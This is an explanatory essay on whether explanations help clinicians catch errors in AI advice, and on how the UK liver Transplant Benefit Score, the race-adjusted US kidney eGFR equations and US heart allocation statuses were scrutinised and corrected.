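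The best-known test of explanations as a remedy is a randomised experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also received image-based explanations.

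Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. Explanations therefore reduced the loss by about 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, which allows for a modest benefit but nothing close to a full recovery. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but the clinicians' accuracy still did not recover.

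Those explanations were coloured patches on an X-ray, and reasons in words might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases each to 101 American radiologists. Some had no help, and others had advice from GPT-4, by then an old model. The advice was a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. (Whether such reasoning describes how a language model reached its answer is a separate question.) Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a bare diagnosis.

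Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that the gain came from radiologists getting better at spotting the model's errors. Radiologists followed the advice 30.4 per cent of the time when the diagnosis and the step-by-step reasoning were both wrong, and 30.6 per cent of the time when a wrong diagnosis came with only a brief, wrong comment. The step-by-step advice was also right more often, in 80 per cent of cases instead of 75. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where all versions were equally right or wrong, although a regression on all the cases that controlled for correctness did find one. The list of five did more harm than good where the model was wrong. Radiologists followed its first suggestion 80.0 per cent of the time when the diagnosis and the justification were both wrong.

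*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice drawn from several types of data, also found a larger gain in following good advice than in rejecting bad advice. Adding written explanations made people rely on the advice slightly more appropriately overall, by 2.1 or 3.8 points depending on how the advice was presented, but they overrode wrong advice no more often than without the explanations. The paper cautions against reading the gain as an improved ability to tell right from wrong advice.

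| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Change in accuracy caused by a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Wrong diagnoses followed | 30.6% | 30.4% (step by step) |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |

None of the three comparisons shows a clear benefit where the model is wrong.

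Some results are more favourable, though most measure overall accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 per cent with AI advice alone and 82.7 per cent when the system also explained itself in dermatologists' terms. The effect was small (Cohen's $d$ = 0.29), and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. A 2024 study of the same approach with 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found no significant gain in accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans scored 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with AI, and 88.5 per cent with AI and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not significant. The evidence on wrong advice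 is also mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians with explanations did better on a combined measure of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues. Explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

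Experts can catch bad advice when it is bad enough. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen that recommended drug doses. The physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting those on which they asked for senior help. The unsafe doses were extreme, however, and because every physician saw explanations, the experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed.

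Eye-tracking gives some reason to doubt that they did. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) had usable recordings from 19 of these physicians. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, but nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation and hardly any at the explanations. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference in attention to the explanations. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them, so a hospital that judged an explanation tool by asking its staff would learn very little about whether it worked.

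An explanation can take attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a scheduling tool liked its explanations, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often they accepted its advice. They also looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which suggested to the researchers that users were reading the explanation instead of checking the plan. A warning officer with only a few minutes has even less attention to spare, and reading an explanation would leave less of it for the sensor readings.

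### Interpretable models or validated ones

If post-hoc explanations reveal little and seldom help people catch errors, a hospital or military command could demand a model that needs no separate explanation, or drop explanations and demand proof that the model works.

Rudin argues that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, and that one usually does for tabular data with meaningful inputs. An interpretable model also lets developers find mistakes in their data, so her argument doesn't depend on the person using it. She mentions a network for reading X-rays that had picked up the word "portable" on the image, which indicates the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs.

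In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that a coloured patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the model's output but not which feature of that area mattered, so the doctor assumes it was the one she would have considered important herself. They recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, and would reserve explanations for developers and auditors who study a model's behaviour across many cases. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published two years later, supports their doubts about using explanations to judge individual decisions.

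*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) uses medical practice to defend validation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that they were right to do so, because careful trials can establish that a treatment works long before theory can explain why. Insisting on interpretable models could therefore lead to avoidable deaths if a more accurate opaque model were available.

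The comparison with drugs is persuasive for a fixed model and a stable population. But while lithium is the same substance in every hospital, a model's inputs change when a hospital buys a new scanner or records blood pressure differently, and a trial conducted before the change may no longer apply. Knowing what the model uses helps an overseer guess which changes will break it. However, the clinicians who saw bone density highlighted and kept trusting the model are a problem for Rudin's argument. Making a flaw visible doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it, so an interpretable model is safer only if someone with enough time and authority examines it before use.

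The two positions differ less than they seem to when data are plentiful, since an interpretable model also needs validation and a validated model may as well be interpretable if that does not reduce accuracy. The dispute is harder to resolve when the event in question almost never happens. If a system makes no errors in $n$ independent tests, the highest error rate $p$ still consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $p$ is roughly $3/n$. Three thousand tests without an error therefore support a claim of at most about one error in a thousand.

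For a missile warning system, the relevant count is much smaller. Its operators would need about 300 years without a false alarm, with the same software and the same kind of traffic in the sky, to show with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once a century. Retraining the system would restart the count. For missed attacks, $n$ is zero because no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so the formula gives no limit. Developers can run thousands of simulated attacks, but the results hold only for attacks like those they thought to simulate. Transplant statisticians have real outcomes to count, though an allocation formula may still be poorly tested for patients with a rare disease.

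When outcomes are missing, an overseer can still learn something by examining the rule. The two-sensor alarm has only four possible combinations of readings, so she could check its response to each one, including the failure of either sensor, without waiting for an attack. Each further sensor doubles the number of combinations, and a neural network that takes in raw images has far too many to check. Even with two sensors, she would learn only what the alarm will do. Neither an explanation of the model nor an interpretable rule can show whether a real attack would produce the signals the designers expected.

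## The British liver allocation score

The formula that ranks British patients for a donor liver is an interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. It consists of regression models, in which each characteristic of a patient or donor has a fixed weight that a statistician can read. Even so, it ranked people with liver cancer implausibly low for more than four years, and it favours older patients partly because of a time limit that its official public description omits.

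### From a donor to a named patient

Before 2018, a liver went first to the transplant centre for the zone where the donor had died, and doctors there chose the patient, mainly by need. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme, which offers most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients anywhere in the country. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues write that they know of no earlier scheme that offered organs according to a statistical prediction of benefit. Livers from donors who died when their circulation stopped still go to a centre, which chooses the patient.

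NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the order in which patients are offered a liver. Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, followed by smaller groups such as children with a rare liver cancer and people who need several organs. If none of them takes the liver, a computer picks one of two lists at random. It picks the list of patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer 90 per cent of the time, and ranks them by their Transplant Benefit Score. Otherwise it picks the list of patients with less typical reasons for needing a transplant, such as unbearable itching, and ranks them by waiting time.

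The centre treating the highest-ranked patient has 45 minutes to respond, and the surgeon may decline the offer, but no doctor can move a patient up the list. Refusals are common. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, gives a median of two offers for each patient who received any, and one patient received 34. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers accepted for patients ranked by the score, a little over a third of all liver transplants in that time.

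### Two predictions and a subtraction

The score is how much longer a patient can expect to live with the liver on offer than without a transplant. Statisticians fitted one model to the records of people on the waiting list and another to those of people who had received a liver. According to the 2025 policy, the calculation uses 16 patient characteristics and six donor characteristics. The patient characteristics include age, blood results that reflect liver and kidney function, fluid in the abdomen and, for those with cancer, the number and size of the tumours. The donor characteristics include age, diabetes and cause of death. Earlier descriptions, such as the one on agediscrimination.info, give the numbers as 21 for the patient and seven for the donor.

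Each model starts from a survival curve $S_0(t)$, the chance that a reference patient is still alive after time $t$. A patient's characteristics multiply the reference patient's risk of death by some factor $r$, which changes the curve to

$$S(t) = S_0(t)^{\,r}$$

If the reference patient has a 50 per cent chance of surviving for five years, a patient with twice the risk has a chance of $0.5^2$, or 25 per cent. The area under a patient's curve is the time he can expect to be alive during the period it covers. The score compares two such areas over five years:

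$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt \;-\; \int_0^5 S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt$$

Patients cannot redo this calculation by hand, though they could with a lender's scorecard. The weights are fixed, but they apply to the patient's risk rather than directly to the score, so the same change in a blood result can add many days to one patient's score and few to another's. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations call the calculation "complex and somewhat abstract" and complain that the weight of each variable is unclear. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood.

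The patient organisations also confirm the five-year limit, and attribute it to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. NHS Blood and Transplant does not state the limit or the weights in its policy. On its web page for the public, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, it says that the scheme should increase "the number of life-years gained", but not that the score counts only the first five years.

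### What the five-year limit does to younger patients

In an invented example, two patients could use the same liver. The younger can expect to live for 3.5 of the next 5 years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, so her score is 1.2 years. The older can expect to live for 2.0 years without a transplant and 4.4 with one, so his score is 2.4 years and he is offered the liver.

Even if a transplant were certain to keep her alive for all five years, she would gain only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 years, which would not put her ahead of him. She could overtake him only if she became so ill that she could expect to live for less than 4.7 − 2.4 = 2.3 of the next five years without a transplant.

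Over a lifetime, she would gain more from the liver than he would. If each patient's yearly risk of death stayed constant, the same invented figures would give these gains:

| Period counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| Whole life | 33 years | 17 years |

Doubling the period to ten years would leave the older patient first. On these assumptions, the younger patient would overtake him only if the score counted about 23 years. The real figure would probably be lower, because the risk of death rises faster in old age. The patient organisations want the score to give more weight to the years after the fifth, but a few more years of follow-up might not be enough to change who comes first.

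A 2024 modelling study measured the effect of age using the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and disease severe enough for the waiting list. The researchers combined these patients' data with representative synthetic data to model the scores, then compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. Both groups had a median of 56 on the UK End-Stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), an older measure of severity based on blood tests.

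| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Expected survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

The older group's median score was nearly twice the younger group's. Almost all of the difference came from the waiting-list model, whose predictions for the two groups differed by 598 days, while the predictions for survival after transplant differed by 26. The five-year limit restricts the scores of these real patients as well as the invented ones. Five years is 1,826 days, so a younger patient with the median waiting-list prediction of 861 days could score at most 965, even if the transplant were certain to succeed. Three-quarters of the older patients scored 1,116 or more.

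Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the waiting list, could score high enough to make an offer likely. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease. The study found that younger patients could qualify for an offer if they were ill enough, so it does not support the claim that Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, made to the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough, however ill. The American and Eurotransplant programmes in the same comparison did not give priority by age.

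The designers could reply that the score works as intended. In 2013 a working group began looking for the system that would give the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. If an older patient will die sooner than a younger one with similar blood results, offering him the liver first prevents more deaths on the list. The 2024 study reports that death rates became equal across age groups after the scheme began, but it also notes that bias in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. Better data could correct such errors, but the objection to the time limit would remain, because even a perfect five-year prediction leaves out what happens after those five years.

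NHS Blood and Transplant had heard this objection before the scheme started. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote a patient group that warned in 2015 that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The developers had chosen five years because their data covered only that period.

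The limit also weakens the main argument for calculating benefit. About 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so the second model predicts roughly 4.5 years for most groups. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, as the old system did, although its promoters had said the main reason for the change was to predict survival after transplant.

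### Cancer that appeared to lengthen life

The score uses separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, because their records came from different sources. For *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe, Harrison and their co-authors ran simulated patients through the calculation. This let them give a patient cancer while keeping everything else about him the same. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the waiting-list model predicted that the patient would live longer with cancer than without it.

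The longer a patient is predicted to live without a transplant, the smaller the predicted benefit of having one. In another invented example, a man can expect to live 2.0 of the next 5 years without a transplant and 4.4 with one, so his score is 2.4. If he also had a tumour, the cancer models might predict 3.0 years without a transplant and 4.2 with one. His score would fall to 1.2, mostly because the models predict that a man with a tumour would survive a year longer without a transplant than the same man with no tumour.

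As a result, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because of the pandemic.

One possible cause is a difference between the two sets of records. If the cancer patients on the waiting list were younger or had healthier livers than the other patients, they would have survived longer on average despite their tumours, and a model fitted to their records would predict longer survival. Each model could still look reasonable on its own, with larger tumours correctly raising the risk in one and worse blood results correctly raising it in both. The absurd result appears only when somebody runs the same patient's data through both models and compares the predictions.

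According to a comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues defended the score in a reply in *The Lancet*, pointing out that younger cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify making some cancer patients wait, but it does not justify predicting that a patient will live longer with a tumour than without one if their liver is otherwise the same.

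### Whether the scheme saves lives

Allen and colleagues, who include some of the scheme's developers, defend it by its results. Before the launch, they used registry data to simulate who would receive livers if patients were ranked by the waiting-list model alone, by the post-transplant model alone, or by the difference between them. They tested these rules on patients whose records they had not used to build the models and judged each rule by deaths on the list and years of life. Ranking by the difference performed best. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly compared with the period before it (p < 0.0001). Survival from joining the list improved (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant did not get worse.

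These are good results, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the score produced them. The scheme also began offering livers nationally instead of regionally, so a very ill patient could now receive one from the other end of the country. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that deaths fell because of this change and better measurement of need.

The later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's October 2025 report gives the proportion of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme and has varied between 6 and 12 per cent since. The later period includes the pandemic, which disrupted both offers and transplants. Survival one year after transplant has not changed significantly.

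These totals could not have revealed the faults, because deaths on the whole list can fall while patients with cancer hardly ever receive an offer, if enough people in other groups do better. The totals also don't measure quality of life during the wait, and the score has no term for it. One patient told the charities that by the second year of a wait of more than three years, they could no longer work or do anything except nap on the sofa.

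### Who monitors the score and what they have changed

The board of NHS Blood and Transplant has statutory responsibility for allocation policy, according to its page *Policies and guidance*. Its Liver Advisory Group writes the liver policy, a smaller core group reviews it, and a clinical governance committee approves it. In 2017, before the launch, NHS Blood and Transplant planned a monitoring committee that would correct unintended consequences. The committee would receive reports every three months at first, then every six months, then once a year. NHS Blood and Transplant's own statisticians write the reports.

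This monitoring detected the problem with cancer. The patient organisations credit it with prompting the correction, and NHS Blood and Transplant replaced the weights and reference curves on 4 October 2022, five months before the letter appeared in *The Lancet*. The committee could see from records of offers that cancer patients were at a disadvantage, and the simulations showed which part of the calculation was implausible.

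The correction was slow. When the statisticians tried to update the weights, they got "some unexpected results", in the words of NHS Blood and Transplant's paper on updating the estimates, and traced them to the waiting-list model's reference year of registration. The advisory group agreed to change that year in spring 2021, and the new weights took effect about eighteen months later. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the update had helped patients with cancer.

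In May 2023, after discussion in the monitoring committee and the core group, NHS Blood and Transplant set the score's weight for being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer. This decision overruled the fitted model, in which the statisticians had found the characteristic statistically significant.

A larger revision is under way. NHS Blood and Transplant commissioned a review of the scheme, and PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from September 2025, describes the draft recommendations. The draft proposed a simpler score based on need that would consider quality of life and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with certain diagnoses would receive extra points, and cancer patients and those now ranked by waiting time would join a single system. The draft also recommended a tool for calculating scores and a way to appeal a patient's priority. According to PSC Support,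 the review found that some changes agreed for the current scheme had not been made after more than five years.

Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by the end of 2025 the committee had finished its work and the project was moving to implementation. The Transplant Benefit Score has remained in place in the meantime. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), published in July and partly written by NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians, still describes it as the current method.

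### What an account of one score would have shown

Suppose NHS Blood and Transplant had written to the younger of the two invented patients: "We expect you to live for 3.5 years without a transplant and 4.7 years with this liver. The patient who received it stood to gain twice as much as you." The models did produce these figures, but she would probably conclude that a transplant could give her little more than another year of life. If the letter had said "3.5 of the next 5 years", she could have seen that nothing after the fifth year counted. A correct account of one score would have been enough to reveal this fault, provided that it defined what the score measured.

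Other kinds of explanation would have identified age without revealing the time limit. A feature attribution could show that being young had lowered her score, and a counterfactual explanation could show that she would have scored higher at 60. Both could be faithful, but she would still think that somebody had decided to give older people priority. Narayanan and colleagues observe that the public material on the scheme focuses on the list of characteristics, although the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness.

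Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that the score existed, according to the *Financial Times* investigation that Narayanan and colleagues summarise. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand. She then found an online calculator built by the team of Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the letter to *The Lancet*. It showed her how the score treated someone of her age, but did not explain the formula.

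A cancer patient would have learned less from an explanation of his own score. It would have listed his blood results and the size of his tumours, and an attribution calculated within the cancer model would have compared him only with other cancer patients. He needed a comparison with the same man without cancer, which meant putting his details through the other model, and he needed to see both predictions behind the score. A lower score with cancer might seem sensible, since the disease can return after a transplant, but a prediction that cancer would make him live longer on the waiting list would not. One such comparison could have suggested a problem, but it took many simulated patients to show that the fault was general.

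The weakness of the post-transplant model is visible only when different patients' predictions are compared. A patient who learns that he can expect 4.5 years with a new liver has no way of knowing that nearly everyone else on the list has a similar figure.

Another fault was outside the formula. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, an untested change entered the liver software and altered how many patients appeared on the list of named offers. The organisation removed the change eight days later. A patient missing from the list that week could have had a correct score, and explaining that score would not have shown why no offer came. To find out, an investigator would need an audit trail showing which version of the software ran, which patients it included and which of the two lists the computer produced.

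An explanation of a single score is much better at exposing mistakes in that patient's data. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains that centres have to send regular updates so that each score reflects the patient's latest results. A patient who could see the values behind his score might notice that a blood test was missing or out of date, and have the record corrected before the next liver became available. PSC Support argues that an appeals process could not work unless patients could see and understand their scores.

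The public may value other qualities more than explanations. *Should AI Allocate Livers for Transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey of 172 people in the United Kingdom, 69 per cent of whom found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers. Respondents valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency more than interpretability. The sample was small, and the questions were about AI in general, not the existing score. The score's history also suggests that people who want impartiality need a way to check for it. Doctors outside NHS Blood and Transplant could test how the score treated age and cancer because they could calculate it for patients of their own choosing.

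## American kidney and heart allocation

For decades, American doctors used equations that estimated higher kidney function for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood test results. Although the equations were public, they kept delaying Black patients' transplants until 2022, when the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national allocation rules, banned the use of race in them. Old laboratory reports then made it possible to calculate how much waiting time many of these patients had lost. American heart allocation has a different weakness. It ranks patients mainly by their current treatment, which their own doctors choose.

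### The race term in the kidney estimate

Doctors rarely measure directly how well the kidneys filter the blood. They estimate it from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail. This estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, is normally above 90 millilitres per minute in adults under 60, and people whose eGFR is below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant. Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, a briefing for the OPTN's board, explains that adults on the list start to build up waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. Those who start building up time earlier generally get a kidney sooner.

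A 1999 equation for estimating kidney function raised the estimate for Black patients by 21 per cent, and its 2009 successor raised it by 15.9 per cent. According to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured kidney function. The developers of the 1999 equation attributed this to greater muscle mass. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call that idea a misconception unsupported by evidence in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*.

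For a man whose creatinine $S$ is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \;\;(\times\, 1.159 \text{ if Black})$$

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7 gets an estimate of 18, so his waiting time can begin. If his record lists him as Black, his estimate is 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9, and he has to wait until his kidneys get worse. His estimate without the race term must fall to 20 ÷ 1.159, or about 17.3, before the adjusted figure reaches 20. At a decline of 1.5 points a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 takes about 1.8 years.

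Before 2021, laboratory reports typically showed the race adjustment openly, giving one value for Black patients and another for everyone else, according to Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). A Black patient whose report gave 21 for Black patients and 18 for everyone else had a faithful counterfactual explanation of why his waiting time had not begun. But he might not have known which equation his hospital used or what the figures meant for his place on the list. The network's Patient Affairs Committee complained about this lack of transparency, according to OPTN (2021), and pointed out that estimates for children ignored race, so the adjustment began when a patient turned 18.

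In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to settle a dispute over whether the race term was justified. Some experts thought that removing race would be an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to divide patients into Black and not Black.

Simply deleting the 1.159 would have caused a new error. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites evidence that an equation without the race term, but with its other coefficients unchanged, underestimates kidney function in Black adults by more. Researchers therefore refitted the whole equation, and the task force recommended the new version in 2021. For the same man it is

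$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}}$$

| Equation | Estimate for a man of 50 with creatinine of 3.7 | Can waiting time begin? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, not Black | 18 | Yes |
| 2009, Black | 21 | No |
| 2021, everyone | 19 | Yes |

The new equation gives a Black man an estimate of kidney function between the two old values. It gives a man who is not Black a slightly higher estimate than before, so he reaches the threshold a little later.

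### Giving back the lost time

The ban took effect on 27 July 2022 and applied only to new estimates. Patients already on the list kept the late starting dates that the old equations gave them. A second rule, OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, took effect on 5 January 2023 and gave every kidney programme a year to review its list. A Black candidate qualified if the records showed an eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term. The candidate's waiting time ran from the date of that test, even if they had joined the list later.

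In Poff's example, a candidate whose values were 22 with the race term and 19 without it would qualify, but one with 14 and 11 would not, because that test put her below the threshold either way. The network's kidney committee added this condition so that only people whom the race term had held back would get the credit. Some members also wanted to exclude patients on dialysis, arguing that they might have lost time because a doctor referred them late, which can happen to anyone. Others replied that an inflated estimate could cause a late referral, and the committees kept dialysis patients eligible.

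The committees considered giving everyone the same amount of time but rejected the idea because the losses varied so much. Stored test results allowed them to correct each case separately. A single old report with both values was enough, and a programme with only one value could calculate the other using any race-neutral equation. The choice of evidence can affect whether a candidate near the threshold qualifies. If the candidate with values of 22 and 19 was a 50-year-old man, the 2021 equation would give him about 20.2, but he would still qualify based on the old report. He would get the starting date that a white man with the same blood results could have had at the time.

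Many patients had no such report. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black candidates whom the transplant centre had to review. The review gave 109 of them more waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21. Another 104 gained none because the centre could not find the necessary laboratory results, and most of the rest had died, left the list or already received a transplant. Blood tests from emergency departments and local clinics often don't appear in a transplant centre's records, and patients who had seen few doctors before their kidneys failed might never have had an earlier test.

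Khazanchi and colleagues published a national study of the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 candidates, of whom 21,119 were credited with a median of 1.7 extra years of waiting time, HCPLive reports. That is a large gain, since the average wait is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The researchers compared the trend in transplants before and after January 2023. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, but it fell equally fast among other candidates, so the decline does not indicate that the benefit was wearing off.

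The policy was not randomly assigned, so some other change in early 2023 could explain the rise. The other candidates provide a partial check, because a general improvement in transplantation should have raised their rate too, and it did not rise significantly. Garimella told ConsultantLive that the gain for Black patients did not reduce transplants for anyone else, which is a stronger claim than the figures support. With a fixed supply of kidneys, a rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among the 31 per cent of candidates who were Black would have reduced the rate for the others by roughly 2.4. The confidence interval for the others runs from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.7, so a smaller loss remains possible.

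The study measured transplants but not lives saved. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of registry data, also found more transplants for Black candidates after the policy began, but no apparent difference in deaths on the list between Black and other candidates. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* adds that transplant centres varied in how consistently they restored waiting time. The policy also did not help people who had never joined the list because of the race term.

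### Treatment as a measure of need

Since 2018 the network has sorted adults waiting for a heart into six statuses, mostly by their treatment. Status 1 is the most urgent and includes patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. This ranking relies on doctors keeping the most drastic treatments for the sickest patients. However, a doctor who knows that a device will move her patient up the list has a reason to use it sooner.

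Zhang, Narang and Jasseron (2024), in *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant*, call the heart allocation system "susceptible to manipulation", and Becker's Hospital Review quotes their paper as naming two methods, overtreatment and requests for exceptions. A loan applicant can raise her credit score by paying off her cards, but a heart patient might raise his status by getting an invasive pump that he does not medically need.

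A doctor can request an exception, which gives a patient a higher status than the written criteria allow, by arguing that the patient is as ill as people who meet them. A review board considers the request, but the patient can hold the higher status before the board receives it. An article by Stanford Medicine (2024), since updated, describes a March 2026 study of children waiting for hearts, which found that those with exceptions were less sick than children who met the standard criteria for the same status. This doesn't prove that their doctors were manipulating the system, since they may have sincerely overestimated the danger to their own patients, but the effect on a child who was passed over is the same either way.

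The statuses also rank adults imperfectly even when nobody games them. In Medscape's *Novel Strategy Could Improve Heart Transplant Allocation*, William Parker of the University of Chicago reports that status 5 patients had worse survival than status 4 patients, mainly because most status 5 patients also had kidney failure. The leaders of the network's heart committee replied that the six statuses worked well and identified the most urgent patients better than the system used before 2018.

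### A score based on measurements

Parker and his colleagues propose replacing the statuses with the US Candidate Risk Score, which predicts the chance that a patient will die or become too ill for a transplant within six weeks. Their latest version, published in *JAMA* on 12 October 2026, uses five laboratory values: albumin, bilirubin, sodium, eGFR, and BNP or NT-proBNP (blood markers of heart strain). It also includes four categories of mechanical support, including balloon pumps and ECMO. Because eGFR is an input, the old race term would have made Black patients look less ill in this score too.

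The score comes from a regression rather than a neural network. In Newswise's *Updating allocation algorithms could help donor hearts reach the transplant patients*, Parker says that when the team built the first version in 2024, they expected a black-box model to be much more accurate, but "a pretty standard regression" did well. This result supports Rudin's case for interpretable models.

When the heart committee heard the proposal in March 2024, several members raised technical objections, which Lyden, White and Parker set out to answer in *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*. One objection was that long-term heart pumps can change a patient's laboratory values. Another was that the sickest patients often receive a heart quickly, so they leave the data before anyone can see whether they would have died without a transplant. A model that ignores this can underestimate how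 dangerous their condition was. To make up for the patients who left, the second version gives more weight to similar patients who stayed on the list. It also counts both deaths and removals from the list for worsening illness.

HealthDay (2026) reports that the new study's score has an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.807, against 0.693 for the six statuses. The AUC is based on pairs of patients waiting on the same date, one who died or became too ill within six weeks and one who did not. It is the chance that the system ranked the first patient as more urgent, with a tie counting as half. The score gets about 81 such pairs in 100 right, and the statuses about 69. Part of the gap arises because two patients who share one of the six statuses are tied, however different their conditions are.

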